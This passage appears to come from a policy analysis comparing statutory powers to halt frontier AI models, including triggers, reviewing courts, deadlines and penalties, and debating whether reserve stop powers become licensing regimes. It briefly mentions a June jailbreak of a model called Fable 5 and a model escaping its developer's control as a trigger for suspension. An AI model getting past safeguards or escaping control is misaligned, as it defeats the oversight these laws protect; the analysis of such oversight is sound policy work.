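| EU AI Act, Article 93(1) | The Commission | For risk-reduction measures, serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | EU courts, afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | An incident that the bill covers | Presumably an ordinary court challenge |
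| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | The judge decides before the model stops |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials named in the statute | Present or imminent severe harm | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

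The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under a literal reading, a present risk meets this test even if the catastrophe is years away. A secretary could therefore argue that a model meets the test as soon as it can give serious help with a biological weapon.

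The secretary could also act before making a full finding. Suppose the department serves a provisional order on the example company on 10 August, a week into its run. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect at once and can last 45 days, until 24 September. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. If the chips sat idle for all 45 days, the company would lose another $108 million.

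A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new written finding each time. A court may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the model stays suspended during the case unless the judge decides otherwise. The order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not escape the order by distilling the model into a new one. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

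The Kill Switch Act has higher fines, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but narrower coverage. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each model counts as a separate system, a model released in March would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would exempt it during its first months, when people know least about it. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the congressional term ends, but it is still in committee.

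Anthropic's draft requires the most before a model can be stopped. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a judge. If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale under the draft. That result suits the company, which would be writing the limits on its own regulator. But before it lost access to Fable 5, the company already supported some power to block dangerous models, and it repeated that view in its protest on 12 June.

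### Whether process duties need a stop power behind them

The classic argument for a reserve power comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator begins at the base with persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. A company that knows it could lose its licence has a reason to cooperate early, so a regulator with severe powers should seldom need to use them. In the earlier bargaining model, a stop power makes refusal worse for the developer.

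The events of June 2026 support part of this argument. The government could try persuasion or force a worldwide shutdown, but it had almost no options in between. It could not fine Anthropic or order it to repair one safeguard within a week. With those powers, officials might have obtained the new classifier without cutting off every user.

The think tank Third Way would go further and require a review of every frontier model before release. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that developers can now walk away from voluntary testing at any time, and that the government's testing centre has a budget of only $15 million. In his view, the government already has a veto in the form of executive orders and export letters, and the proposal would add rules to it. He points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 but received no such order, which made the decision look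 political. He also concedes that a formal review could be slow and that a future administration could abuse it.

ARI wants to reserve the stop power for cases that ordinary standards fail to anticipate. Officials could act immediately, but would have to bring substantial evidence to a court within three days. The order would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. ARI's plan suits a process duty better than Third Way's because a company may proceed if it gets no ruling.

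Opponents of any reserve power answer that it will turn into a licence whatever the statute says. A developer about to spend $108 million on chips will ask officials in advance whether they object. Officials have little reason to say they don't, since the public will blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a delayed product. Customers and investors then learn to wait for the government's answer. Roughly the same thing happened with GPT-5.6 within a month of an order that ruled out licensing.

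The old chemicals law is the best evidence that a reserve power to block a product need not become a licensing requirement. For 40 years the EPA could seek to restrict any new chemical, yet the great majority reached the market without a formal decision. The power became a licensing requirement only when Congress stopped treating the EPA's silence as consent. The comparison is imperfect, because the EPA was too busy to look hard at most notices and an AI regulator would not be. But it suggests that legislators can keep process duties from turning into a licensing requirement if the company may proceed when the deadline passes, and if officials who want to stop it have to prove their case quickly to someone else.

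Even if the statute gave the government no power to stop a model, officials could still try to do so under export law. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary who cited military-intelligence users and emerging technology, as the June letter did, could argue that the ban did not apply. The developer would then have to prove in court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. Anthropic's draft is reportedly broader and would bar every other department and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A legislature that wants duties without a veto would need a clause of that kind, and would have to accept that it also limits what the government can do when the danger is real.
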